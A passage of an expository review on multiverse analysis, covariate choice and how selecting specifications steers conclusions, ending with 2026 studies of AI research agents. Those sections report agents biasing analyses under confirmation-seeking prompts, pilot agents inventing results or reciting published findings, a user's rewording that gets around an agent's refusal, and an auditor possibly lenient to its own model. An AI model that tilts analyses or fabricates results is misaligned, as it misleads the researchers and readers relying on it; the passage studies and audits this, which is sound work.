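Simonsohn and colleagues had already advised against varying covariates as a routine check. In a 2018 version of their paper, which Del Giudice and Gangestad quote, they wrote that analyses with and without a set of covariates are "different answers to different questions". In the 2015 version, they explained that adjusting for another variable often changes what an effect means, while switching outlier rules usually changes it little. They wanted their method to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, but they regarded the choice of covariates as part of the theory.

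Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015) varied only the covariates. They examined how each of 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables from a large American health survey was associated with death from any cause. For each variable they fitted 8,192 (2¹³) models, one for every possible combination of 13 covariates. They called the resulting spread of estimates the "vibration of effects". For 31% of the variables they found a "Janus effect", in which estimates near the two ends of the distribution point in opposite directions.

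The 13 covariates included heart disease, diabetes, drinking and physical activity, and their causal roles must vary with the predictor. Heart disease is a mediator when the predictor is smoking, because smoking kills partly by causing it. If the predictor is a heart drug, heart disease is more likely to be a confounder, because it leads people to take the drug and also raises their risk of dying. No single list of optional covariates can therefore suit all 417 predictors. Del Giudice and Gangestad conclude that estimates ought to change, sometimes dramatically, when an analyst adds or removes such variables, and that readers shouldn't take the change as a sign of instability.

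The objection is sound when analysts present the spread as a measure of robustness, but it has less force when they use the spread to find covariates that need attention. *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery in observational biomedical data* describes a later tool for doing this, which fits millions of models to widely reported associations, such as the one between carrots and eyesight, and identifies the covariates behind contradictory results. This can show an analyst that a covariate matters, but not whether to adjust for it, because adjusting for either a confounder or a collider can change an estimate substantially.

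Simonsohn and colleagues advised that covariates shouldn't "usually" vary across specifications, but they varied the control variables in their own hurricane set. If both naming practice and death tolls changed over the decades, time is a confounder, and the one-third of the specifications that don't control for it are biased. The word "usually" leaves room for exceptions, but they gave no rule for recognising one.

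### When the causal model is in dispute

The framework works smoothly in the simulation because everyone agrees about age, pain and the genotype, but in real research these judgments may be as contested as the finding. Rohrer and colleagues accept the distinctions between the three types in theory but expect Type U decisions to be common. They also note that the classification depends heavily on what the analyst knows about the field and statistics. Even honest researchers may therefore end up with different multiverses.

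In a 2025 political science study, two researchers published 3.6 billion estimates on four topics and concluded that many well-studied effects were unstable. Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist in Munich, re-specified one of the four analyses, on whether stronger trade unions go with higher social spending. She excluded inferior estimators, nonequivalent samples and measures, and models that left out confounders or adjusted for consequences of the supposed cause. This left 1,152 of 92,160 specifications, or 1.25%. Including unjustified models can "vastly overstate uncertainty", according to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), an announcement from her own university chair.

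Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), who produced the original estimates, objected in *Reply to Auspurg* that her rules presuppose answers to open questions. Adjusting for a collider causes bias, but so does leaving out a confounder, and scholars often disagree about which variable is which. None of the three well-known indices of democracy is plainly the best. A theory about unions might apply to all the OECD countries, to the European Union or only to Western Europe. They argued that narrowing the set of specifications "risks assuming away what sensitivity analyses are meant to explore".

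They added that over 65% of the coefficients in Auspurg's restricted set were still not significant, and took this as confirmation that the result was fragile. The figure shows that poor specifications weren't the only reason for the weak support. It doesn't show that the justified specifications contradict one another, because a coefficient can miss significance simply because the estimate is imprecise. It is also evidence against the worry that removing specifications will always make a claim look well supported, since Auspurg removed nearly 99% of them and most of those left still didn't support this one.

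Pruning can still hide fragility. If the researchers in the inflammation study had been confident that fatigue was a collider and had classed it as a Type N decision, they would have reported six significant results out of six. Readers would not have learned that another causal model, which fits the data equally well, puts the effect at about zero. In the simulation the researchers would have been right about fatigue, but they could not have confirmed this from their results.

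For cases like this, Del Giudice and Gangestad rely on the Type U rule, which says researchers should run a separate multiverse under each causal model, report both, and then ask whether a convincing argument favors one of them or what further evidence would settle the matter. For fatigue, they suggest experiments or better theory. They respond to the concern that researchers might sort options to suit themselves by saying that every classification needs a detailed justification from evidence or theory, which readers can inspect.

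The Type U rule answers much of the objection because researchers can run the analysis without settling a causal dispute, and the disputed options stay in it. But the conclusion becomes conditional: inflammation affects depression if fatigue is a collider, and apparently does not if fatigue is a mediator. The combinatorial problem also returns, since two disputed variables with two possible roles each can require four separate multiverses, and five can require 32. Rohrer and colleagues note the extra work for authors and readers.

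Okubo has turned the rule into a procedure for larger sets. The analyst draws a small number of rival causal diagrams, and software works out which combinations of covariates give a valid estimate under each one. The variance of the estimates then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance within diagrams + variance between the diagrams' averages

Okubo calls the second part, divided by the total, the structural share. A high share suggests that the spread comes mainly from the causal dispute rather than from arbitrary choices. In the inflammation study, the share would be above 90% if the two causal models were weighted equally. But the share alone can mislead. When Okubo simulated data in which the disputed causal links had no effect, chance differences still produced a median share of 49%. The analyst therefore has to check that the gap between diagrams is larger than sampling error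 would explain.

Okubo tried the procedure on three data sets, and pruning had a different effect in each. The hurricane result stayed weak under every diagram, so poor covariates did not cause its fragility. In a study of job training, estimates of the effect on earnings had ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of $1,700. The sign changes came from specifications that omitted earnings before the programme. With those earnings included, the estimates were close to a gain of $1,000, and a comparison with experimental evidence supported including them.

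The third case was the wage premium for union members. One in five estimates in the full set was negative, and the finding was not robust by a conventional measure. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a worker's occupation and industry are confounders or mediators. Okubo drew seven diagrams to cover the possibilities. The premium was positive and significant under six, so the full set had made a fairly consistent finding look fragile. Under the seventh, occupation influences who joins a union and union membership later influences occupation, so no combination of the available covariates can isolate the premium. Okubo reports this diagram alongside the others and accepts that the finding can be considered consistent only if the seventh diagram is wrong.

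Someone still has to decide which diagrams to draw. Okubo asks for a cited mechanism or an explicit argument behind each disputed link, and wants the set to include the least favourable diagram anyone could reasonably defend. These requirements make the judgment easier to criticise, but the set will still lack any diagram that nobody proposes. *Which Covariates to Adjust for?* (2025) addresses the same problem statistically, for cases where neither the data nor knowledge of the field can show which covariates are valid.

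Causal diagrams also leave many measurement and sampling decisions open. Ganslmeier and Vlandas found that results in their four political science cases shifted far more with the outcome measure or the sample than with the covariates. An analyst could treat those choices as Type U decisions too, and run a separate multiverse for each index of democracy and each group of countries. This works only if the analyst recognises the uncertainty. Someone who is sure that one index is best will class the choice as Type N and drop the other indices.

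## How the choice of specifications can produce a conclusion

An analyst can run every specification in a set and report every result, yet still determine the conclusion by choosing the set. Full disclosure stops the analyst from hiding unwelcome results, but it does little about specifications the analyst never ran, or about welcome results repeated across many specifications.

### A worked example

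Suppose an effect appears only when a researcher uses outcome measure A. There are also two ways to handle missing data and two ways to handle outliers, but neither choice affects the result. If A is the only outcome measure included, the multiverse has 2 × 2 = 4 specifications, and all four show the effect.

The researcher then adds one weak outcome measure, such as a single question from a long questionnaire. The set doubles and support drops to 4 of 8. With four weak measures, there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 specifications and support drops to 4 of 20. The data and the four estimates under measure A do not change, and each report would be complete and accurate.

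The researcher could also increase support. Starting from measure A and one weak measure, where 4 of 8 specifications support the hypothesis, they could add three near-copies of A, each the same questionnaire with one item missing. Support would then be 16 of 20. Two analysts could therefore each publish 20 specifications on the same data, one reporting 20% support and the other 80%.

We can't tell from the arithmetic which of them skewed the set. If the four added measures are as good as A, 4 of 20 fairly describes a fragile result, and the set with A alone is misleading.

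### Six ways to tilt a set

| Move | Effect on support for the claim | What readers of the full results can see |
|---|---|---|
| Add weak options | Usually lowers it | The weak options, which they can remove |
| Add near-copies of favourable options | Raises it | The copies, which they can remove |
| Leave out a threatening fork | Keeps it high | Nothing, unless they think of the fork themselves |
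| Rule a threatening option invalid | Keeps it high | The ruling, if the analyst publishes it |
| Fix a fork at a convenient default | Either | The default, but no results for the alternatives |
| Choose the inference method | Either | The method, but not what another would have given |

Added specifications are easier to undo than omitted ones. A reader who distrusts the weak measures can delete those rows and recalculate, provided the set is small enough to inspect, but can't recalculate with rows that are missing. Suppose the example had another fork, whether to adjust for age, and the effect under measure A disappears with the adjustment. The effect then appears in 4 of 8 specifications if the fork is included, and in 4 of 4 if it is left out.

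People who doubt a finding can choose specifications as freely as people who defend it. Bryan et al. (2019) argue in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that a null result in a replication study can come from the replicators' own analytic choices.

Rejecting an option as invalid looks more respectable than omitting it, because the analyst gives a reason. Even if the reason is correct, applying it unevenly can bias the conclusion, for example when an analyst rejects one outcome measure because nobody has validated it but admits another unvalidated one. Readers can catch this only if the analyst publishes the reasons for admitting options as well as for rejecting them.

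Researchers can choose a default that affects their conclusion without any bad motive. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis based on her 2019 study with Przybylski, Amy Orben dropped respondents with missing answers from every specification because this saved computing time. She warned that the rule could bias the estimates, since a teenager's health or family background might affect whether they finish the questionnaire. Because every specification used the rule, readers can't tell from the specification curve how much it mattered.

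A small change in the inference method can change whether a specification counts as support for a conclusion. An estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.09 has a p-value of about 0.03. If a stricter method makes the standard error 20% larger, the p-value rises to about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the specification no longer counts as support.

The choice of specifications can also affect the result of a joint test of the whole set. Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, simulated a treatment that had no effect on the outcome and a single confounder related to both. They used two specifications. The one that adjusted for the confounder gave an estimate near 0 and the other gave an estimate near 1, so the median was about 0.5. A standard specification-curve test of that median gave a false positive in all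 100 simulated data sets. Averaging the models with weights based on how well they fitted the data gave no false positives. The simulation favors this weighting because its only covariate belongs in the model, unlike fatigue in the inflammation study.

### Teenagers and technology

The best-documented human case is the dispute between Orben and Przybylski (2019) and Twenge, Haidt, Lozano and Cummins (2022), who re-analysed the same data. The data cover 355,358 participants in three large surveys of teenagers, two American (the Youth Risk Behavior Survey and Monitoring the Future) and one British (the Millennium Cohort Study).

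Orben and Przybylski found median coefficients of −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032 in the three surveys. These are in standard deviations, so in the first survey a teenager one standard deviation above average in technology use would be expected to score 0.035 standard deviations lower in well-being. Orben and Przybylski judged the association too small to justify a change in policy. They noted that eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with well-being as technology use was, a comparison that newspapers reported.

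Twenge and colleagues found medians between −0.11 and −0.24 for social media use among girls. By their reckoning, social media had a stronger association with girls' mental health than binge drinking, obesity or hard drug use did. They had first reproduced the 2019 results using the 2019 choices, so a coding error can't explain the gap. Four choices separate the two sets:

| Choice | Orben and Przybylski | Twenge and colleagues |
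|---|---|---|
| Technology | Every activity, including television, and the average of them all, in one set | Specific activities such as social media, analysed separately |
| Sex | Boys and girls together | Boys and girls separately |
| Control variables | Either none or a fixed list drawn from earlier research | Possible mediators removed from the list |
| Well-being | Questions alone and in combination | Equal weight for each scale |

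Orben and Przybylski combined questions so freely because earlier researchers had picked items from within and across questionnaires, and a set limited to the official scales could not have been compared with their results. Twenge and colleagues, for example, had built a new scale in 2017 out of depression and self-esteem items. When Orben placed the 2017 choices on her curves for Monitoring the Future, the social media result was at the 12th percentile, close to the negative end. The two television results were at the 15th and 16th, and the result for reading news online was at the 55th.

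The 2019 set of specifications makes sense as a critique of what researchers had been doing, but it is harder to defend as an estimate of how technology use relates to well-being. The British survey alone allowed 603,979,752 specifications, of which Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004. Those used 1,667 measures of well-being, 1,607 of which were random combinations of questions.

Del Giudice and Gangestad criticised the shortened questionnaires as unreliable, but unreliability probably explains little of the gap in the British data. If every possible combination of items was equally likely to be drawn, a typical one from the 25-item questionnaire had 12 or 13 items. By the formula in the previous section, its reliability would be about 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the full version, and the correlation would shrink by only about 9%.

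Combining questions also gives parents' and teenagers' reports arbitrary weights. Parents answered 25 questions about their child's well-being, and teenagers answered 24 about their own. Because each extra question doubles the number of combinations, the parents' answers account for two thirds of the 604 million specifications. The median was about zero for parents' reports and −0.046 for teenagers' reports, so sampling evenly from all the specifications would probably have put the overall median closer to zero. Orben and Przybylski avoided this by sampling almost equal numbers of measures from parents and teenagers.

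The objection to the control variables is that some may be effects of social media use. The British list includes closeness to parents and attitude to school. If heavy use of social media damages a girl's relationship with her parents, and her well-being suffers as a result, closeness to parents is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the harm from the estimate. But a girl who already gets on badly with her parents may be unhappy and spend more time online for that reason, which would make closeness a confounder. Both are plausible, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't distinguish them. The median was −0.068 without any controls and −0.005 with the full list, so the choice matters a great deal here. The published figure of −0.032 lies about midway between the two and corresponds to neither view of the controls.

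The larger figures that Twenge and colleagues report depend on making several of these choices together, each of which is defensible and likely to strengthen the association. In the 2019 set, the British median for social media alone was still only −0.056, about half of the smallest median they report for girls.

The choice of summary also affects how the 2019 results look. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, 323 of 372 specifications (87%) gave a negative and significant coefficient. With about 62,000 teenagers in a typical specification, even a coefficient of −0.035 is easily significant. A writer could therefore accurately describe the same results as showing either a robust association or a negligible one.

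Semken and Rossell, who belonged to neither team, re-analysed two of the three surveys and reported each technology and each outcome separately. In the American survey, teenagers who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of suicidal thoughts compared with those who used none, but heavy television viewers had no such increase. In the British survey, heavy social media users had 2.72 times the odds of depressive symptoms by their own account, but about half the odds (0.49) of serious difficulties by their parents' account.

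That last result supports neither side's main claim, and a median across informants hides it. The larger numbers are also partly due to presentation, since comparing the heaviest users with non-users makes an association look bigger than reporting a coefficient per standard deviation does. The difference between girls and boys was significant when Semken and Rossell scored well-being on a continuous scale, but not when they divided teenagers into two groups.

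Much of the disagreement is about the estimand. An average over all teenagers and all screens is a different quantity from an average for girls and social media, and both estimates can be right. It would be overreaching to apply the 2019 conclusion to a policy aimed at social media, or the 2022 conclusion to screens in general. All of these analyses measure associations, so none of them shows that technology causes the difference.

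Critics have since made the same argument about other studies. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, a commentary in a psychology journal, objects that the three studies blend groups and technologies together and so hide consistent evidence of harm. One of the three, *A Multiverse Analysis of the Associations Between Internet Use and Well-Being* (Vuorre and Przybylski, 2024), relates internet access and use to eight measures of well-being. In *Where Science Meets Discourse*, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) pointed out in reply that they had estimated associations separately for each country and analysed each technology separately. They added that they had never set out to study teenage girls' use of social media. This is a fair defence, but it also means the studies can't settle the question their critics care about.

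None of the sets of specifications in the dispute covers every possibility. Haidt argues on After Babel that social media may harm a whole generation, including teenagers who don't use it, because it changes how their friends spend time. If so, comparing heavy users with light users would understate the harm, whichever specifications an analyst includes.

### Vaccination and deaths

Orben's and Twenge's teams agreed on the direction of the association they studied, but Cantone and Tomaselli (2023), in *Theory and methods of the multiverse*, show that ordinary-looking choices can reverse the direction of a result. They used daily data from 186 countries in 2021 to ask whether vaccination campaigns reduced deaths among people infected with COVID-19. They varied nine choices, including how to measure vaccination, how to fill in missing figures, and whether to look for an effect on deaths after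 7, 14 or 21 days. Combining the options gave 2,880 specifications. Vaccination was associated with significantly fewer deaths in 79% of them and significantly more in 14%.

The most revealing fork is how to handle lasting differences between countries. Countries with many old people tend to have more deaths from the virus, and many of them also vaccinated early, so a naive comparison makes vaccination look worse than it is. An analyst can adjust for age and population density, or use fixed effects, a method that in essence compares each country with itself over time. Each option appears in 576 specifications, and the average estimates translate into these reductions in the risk of death:

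| Adjustment for differences between countries | Average reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Neither age nor density | 13% |
| Density only | 26% |
| Age only | 55% |
| Age and density | 61% |
| Country fixed effects | 82% |

No specification with fixed effects showed a significant increase in deaths. The 413 specifications that did show one are all among the other 2,304. An analyst who wanted to cast doubt on vaccines could set this fork to "neither", call that the simplest model, and then carefully vary the other eight forks. The resulting set of 576 specifications would look thorough.

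Cantone and Tomaselli think changing as little as possible is the least detectable way to steer a result. They propose measuring the distance between two specifications by counting the choices on which they differ, which would make it easier to find single changes that have a large effect.

They are more optimistic than Del Giudice and Gangestad about large sets, and suggest that separate biases will tend to cancel out if nobody is trying to push the estimates in a particular direction, a condition that a motivated analyst breaks. Their own data support the idea only modestly, since the whole set averages a 54% reduction, while earlier studies of vaccines had mostly found 75–80%.

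They also used those earlier studies to help judge which of their specifications to trust. There are good independent reasons to prefer fixed effects in this case, but when the answer to a question is less settled, selecting the specifications that agree with the expected result would be another way to bias the set.

### Analysts' views and their models

Borjas and Breznau tested whether researchers' opinions are related to the models they choose. They used an experiment in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, were given the same data and asked whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes. Before the teams started, the organisers asked the researchers for their views on immigration policy. The teams estimated 1,253 models, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

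Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had a more positive effect on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find a more negative one. Borjas and Breznau traced the difference to decisions about research design. The participants also reviewed one another's methods and gave lower scores to teams with strong views in either direction.

The researchers' opinions could not be randomly assigned, so they may correlate with other traits, such as the discipline a researcher trained in. The pattern is also not enough to tell how each team chose its models. Some teams may have tried several models and kept the one they liked, while others may have sincerely found one model more sensible because its result seemed more believable. Either way, if the models from all the teams were pooled, the support share would depend partly on who signed up.

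### The argument about research agents

A similar worry about research agents rests on four premises:

1. The summary depends on which specifications are in the set.
2. The agent decides which specifications are in the set.
3. The agent's reward depends on the summary.
4. The agent can foresee which options will help.

If all four conditions hold, the agent will probably favour options that lead to the rewarded summary. It could do so without inventing data, hiding a result or making a false statement.

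The result of a multiverse analysis depends arithmetically on which specifications are included, but how much this matters varies. No plausible rule for including specifications could have made the results support the hurricane claim, for example. The risk that the choice of specifications will produce the conclusion is greatest when results split along one or two analytic choices, as they do for vaccination.

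Whether the agent decides which specifications to include depends on how people build the system. Gao and Xiao split the work between two agents, so neither has full control, but the second agent can't restore an option that the first never listed. If a person supplies a fixed list of specifications and the agent only runs them, the agent doesn't decide which ones are included.

The premise about reward is the least certain of the four. It would clearly hold if developers trained an agent on a score that rose with the number of confirmed hypotheses. It could also hold less directly, if the people who rate the agent's reports prefer clear findings to muddled ones, or if users keep asking until they get a report they like. It would not hold for an agent rewarded for correct code and complete documentation instead. An agent built to find weaknesses in published papers might have the opposite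 incentive, to make sound results look fragile.

An agent can know from statistics textbooks, before it sees any data, that noisy measures, small samples and adjustment for mediators usually lower support. The size of the change is harder to predict. Adding controls barely moved the median in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, from −0.035 to −0.034, but removed most of the association in the British survey.

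But the agent doesn't need to be right every time. Suppose half of the borderline options at a fork support the claim, and the agent can tell which ones with 70% accuracy. If it admits only the options it expects to support the claim, about 70% of them will.

Analysts can also foresee results from published research. In *Improving Transparency*, Orben points out that when a data set is freely available, scientists can't convincingly show that they knew nothing about it before choosing their analysis, and she concludes that registering hypotheses in advance is not a general solution for such data. The problem is at least as serious for an agent whose training text may include dozens of papers on the same survey. A complete log of the agent's computations would reveal any trial analyses it ran, but not what it had learned in training.

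The argument can hold even if the agent cannot predict anything about a particular data set. If training rewards favourable summaries, it will reinforce whatever habits of selection tend to produce them. A person can achieve the same thing without training the agents, by commissioning 20 of them and publishing the report they like best, and each of the 20 reports may be honest.

The premises establish that agents have an opportunity, and in some systems an incentive, to choose specifications that favor a particular conclusion. Experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

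### Deliberate tilting, habit and honest disagreement

The results alone can't show why a set of specifications favors one conclusion. Comparing the specifications chosen under different conditions is more informative.

An analyst who deliberately biases a set of specifications chooses them for the conclusion they favour. Such an analyst should choose differently if the desired conclusion is reversed but the data and question stay the same. Researchers can easily test this on an AI agent by giving it the same task many times with different hints about the hoped-for answer. The test is much harder to run on people, who remember their earlier answer and usually guess the purpose.

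An agent that chooses specifications out of habit should make the same choices when the desired result is reversed. If it always drops respondents with missing data because most of the papers in its training text do, it can still bias the conclusion, and in the same direction across hundreds of studies. An agent that copies common practice also picks up any bias in what journals publish, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. Asking such an agent to be impartial would change nothing, because no preference about the conclusion guides its choices.

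People who honestly disagree can state a rule and apply it even where it hurts their case. Twenge and colleagues gave general reasons for each of their four changes, and Orben and Przybylski disclosed the separate medians that their critics could use against them. Yet both teams chose sets of specifications that suited views they had already expressed. Orben writes that she began the project after criticising Twenge's 2017 paper on a blog. Because of these earlier views, neither team was well placed to notice which of its own choices a neutral analyst would have questioned. The earlier views are not evidence of bad faith, since people often hold a view because they find the reasons for it convincing.

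## How AI research agents choose specifications

In 2026 several groups gave many copies of an AI agent the same data and question and compared the copies' choices. The groups took their designs from human many-analyst studies, in which many teams analyse one data set independently.

An agent's choice of specifications can be skewed because someone asks for a particular result, because the model tends to favor certain specifications, or because the agent never considers an alternative. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, adding a second model may offset the first one's tendencies, but both may still omit the same specification.

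### When the prompt asks for a result

Bertran and colleagues tested how prompts affected AI agents' analyses of three data sets: the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys. The hypothesis for the surveys was that people who watch more television news hold policy positions that match their ideology more closely. Each agent received one data set, one hypothesis, a fixed estimand and one of five prompts. It then had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a statistical model and report an estimate, a p-value and a verdict on the hypothesis. The agents ran on two Claude models and two Qwen models. A separate AI auditor then checked every run.

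| Prompt | What it told the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | Nothing about the expected result | 23% |
| Favourable | The hypothesis is true, and a manuscript depends on this analysis | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, by any means, without mentioning the exercise in the report | 57% |

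The share of runs in which the agent judged the hypothesis supported was higher under the last prompt than under the first, by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 points in the programming trial. Stating an expectation had little effect by itself, since the sceptical and favourable prompts gave fairly similar results. Borjas and Breznau found a link between views and results among human teams, but the people on those teams had their own convictions, while the agents had only read a paragraph.

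The two confirmation-seeking prompts told the agent to try many transformations, subgroups and models, use one-sided tests, prefer whichever margin of error made the evidence look strongest, and add robustness checks that reinforced the conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that agents will often carry out a plan for biasing an analysis when given one, but it is weaker evidence that they would devise the plan themselves. No prompt told the agent to search for evidence against the hypothesis, so the gap of 34 to 66 points is between skeptical agents and agents told to search for support. The gap might be wider if the skeptical agents had also been told to search for evidence for their side.

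### What the auditor caught

Bertran and colleagues added the auditor after pilot runs in which some agents invented their results and others recited published findings about the football data from memory. The auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the whole conversation, including the code and its output, and scored the analysis on 13 criteria, such as whether it targeted the right estimand and whether the conclusion went beyond the evidence. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%).

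As the table shows, it rejected more than half of the runs under the confirmation-seeking prompts, where it often noted specification searches and overclaiming. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts, especially in the programming trial, but did not close it.

The auditor had some advantages that a journal reviewer would lack. It could see searches that the final report left out. It also had a scoring guide that called for two-sided p-values, while the confirmation-seeking prompts recommended one-sided tests, so some of the runs with those prompts broke a written rule. A more careful attempt to steer the result would be harder for an auditor to detect.

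The auditor also used the same model as one group of analysts, Sonnet 4.5. Under the neutral prompt, it rejected only 5% of that group's runs, compared with 19% to 29% for the other three models. The auditor may have been lenient toward runs from its own model, or Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work. It was not lenient throughout, because it rejected 48% of Sonnet 4.5's runs under the strongest prompt. Only an independent check of the same runs could distinguish between the two explanations. In under 1% of analyses, an agent's verdict contradicted the sign of its estimate. The auditor missed some of these cases, and Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a simple program.

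A more basic limit is that the auditor judged each run separately. Analyses that are acceptable individually can all favor the same conclusion, and an auditor that never sees them together can't detect that pattern. If someone pooled the surviving runs into a multiverse, the share supporting the hypothesis would still depend on the prompt.

### Milder requests

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested a shorter instruction and found a smaller effect. Claude Code and Codex analysed how immigration affects support for social policy, with 20 runs per agent under each prompt. One prompt contained the instruction to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration lowers support. Each run produced several estimates. The share that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7%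 for Codex, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped fully for both agents.

For Claude Code, the prompt mainly affected the verdict. One run loosened its significance threshold to include a p-value of 0.10, while none of Codex's 20 runs went that far. The share of Codex's estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Codex may have run fewer of the analyses that would produce such estimates, but with only 20 runs, the drop could also be due to chance.

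This result matters for interpreting the gap that Bertran and colleagues found, because they counted verdicts, which can change even when the specifications don't. In their football and programming data, the confirmation-seeking prompts also lowered the p-values, so the agents must have changed their analyses. In the election surveys, the p-values differed much less between prompts, so more of the 34-point gap there probably came from how the agents interpreted their results.

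Users also make such requests in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff run A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the outcomes. In several sessions, an agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days. One user told the agent that the result would be significant without a certain date, and asked for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". The user had chosen the exclusion for its result and wanted a justification for it. Asher and colleagues, who tested whether coding agents will search for significant results, found that wording a request this way can get around an agent's refusal.

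These incidents show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but the paper gives no rate for them, so how common it is remains unknown. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics and time windows and for exclusions added after the results are in. Auditing the pattern of behaviour over a session is closer to what a specification set needs than checking one final analysis.

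### Habits of particular models

An agent can also favour one answer without being asked to. Gao and Xiao didn't tell the 150 agents in their pilot which result they wanted. They asked how six features of trading in a large American stock fund had changed between 2015 and 2024, including trading volume, volatility and market efficiency. A market is efficient in this sense if past price changes don't help to predict the next one. Autocorrelation measures this directly by correlating successive price changes. The variance ratio compares how much prices vary over long intervals with how much their variation over short intervals would imply.

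Of the 100 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% chose autocorrelation, while all 50 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, chose variance ratios. On three of the questions, between 64% and 88% of the Opus agents took logarithms, compared with between 4% and 31% of the Sonnet agents. The distributions of estimates from the two models differed significantly on all six questions.

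Whether an agent concluded that trading volume had risen or fallen depended on its habitual way of measuring volume. Agents that measured it in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Every estimate was statistically significant, and both findings are correct because the price of a share rose over the period. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with OpenAI's models, 34 of 35 Codex agents did so. About 60% of the Claude agents would therefore have supported a claim that trading volume had risen, compared with about 3% of the Codex agents.

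The two groups were answering different questions, and one more line in the instructions could have specified which to answer. More detailed instructions leave agents fewer choices to make by habit. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team from the football project and let them depart from it where they saw reason to, the estimates clustered around that team's original result.

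Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, compared one model's choices with those of human experts. They took a project in which 164 research teams had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European index futures, and gave the same project instructions to GPT-5.2 in 158 separate runs. These are some of the choices on the question of whether the market had become more or less efficient:

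| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend to the efficiency measure over time | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes from one period to the next | 58% | 0% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Remove the opening and closing periods of trading | 24% | 0% |
| Exclude certain days | 16% | 1% |
| Use daily values | 32% | 1% |

Three earlier OpenAI models chose in much the same way. On some decisions, however, the runs varied about as much as the human teams, or more. They split 71% to 29% between variance ratios and autocorrelation, close to the human split of 63% to 37%. For the question about the share of trading done for clients, the runs divided almost evenly between measuring volume in euros and in contracts, while 70% of the human teams used contracts.

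A habit seen in one setting may not carry over to another, either. The Codex agents in Gao and Xiao's check ran on close relatives of GPT-5.2, yet 25 chose autocorrelation and only nine chose variance ratios. The data, the instructions and the software around the model differed between the two studies, and any of these could explain the reversal. Gao and Xiao's claim that model families have stable "empirical styles" is well supported only for agents working under the same conditions.

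The AI runs' narrow choices did not always produce a narrow range of estimates. The middle half of the AI estimates covered a smaller range than the middle half of the human estimates on three of the six questions, about the same range on one and a larger range on two. On the clients' share of trading, the range was 0.1 percentage points a year for the AI runs and 1.2 for the human teams. A reader who saw only the AI estimates for this question could conclude from their close agreement that the method hardly matters, but the human results show that it does.

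### Options that no agent proposes

Huang and colleagues list options for the market-efficiency question that can combine into 1,440 specifications. Together, the human teams used every option. The options that at least one AI run used can combine into only 60 specifications, or 4% of the total. Averaging the results of the 158 AI runs would not show what results the other 1,380 specifications give.

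Gao and Xiao found a similar gap. All 150 of their agents estimated a trend by ordinary regression and none averaged the relative changes, whereas 58% of the teams in the human project did. Gao and Xiao note that their instruction sheet may be partly responsible. It asked for "the average per-year change in percentage points" and a test against no change, which suggests a trend regression. An agent that followed this hint may still have been able to propose the alternative.

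Huang and colleagues' experiment makes it less likely that that explanation is complete. Their prompt combined the materials that the human teams had received. The required result was an average yearly change in percentage terms, and the example given was a measure that goes from 1 to 2, which counts as a change of +100%. If anything, the example seems to point towards relative changes. With these instructions, 95 of the 164 human teams averaged relative changes, but none of the 158 AI runs did.

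The comparison is imperfect. The human teams reported their own choices in a survey, whereas a second GPT-5.2 agent classified the AI runs by reading their code, and it had to pick the closest match when none was exact. The prompt also contained programming requirements written for the agents, including one to compute the measures month by month. This may help explain why 82% of the AI runs used monthly values for the clients' share of trading, compared with 21% of the human teams.

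The set-up may also explain why no AI run treated outliers. The exchange's data were confidential, so the model never saw them. It wrote a program from a description of the variables and a few sample rows, and got feedback only if the program crashed or its output was incomplete or looked wrong. A person who plots the data will notice a strange value and wonder what to do about it, but the model had no chance to do this. The result may not apply to agents that can explore the data.

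Leaving out an option can also be the right decision. Huang and colleagues show that averaging daily relative changes and scaling them up to a year biases the estimate downwards. Among the specifications for market efficiency, those with daily values had a lower quartile about 1,560 percentage points below that of the rest. The AI runs avoided some absurd results by not using that combination. Huang and colleagues use "AI error" to mean any departure from the human distribution, and they take no position on whether the humans or the AI runs are right. The gap remained when they compared the runs with the eight human teams that scored highest on experience, reproducible code and peer ratings, though that is a small benchmark.

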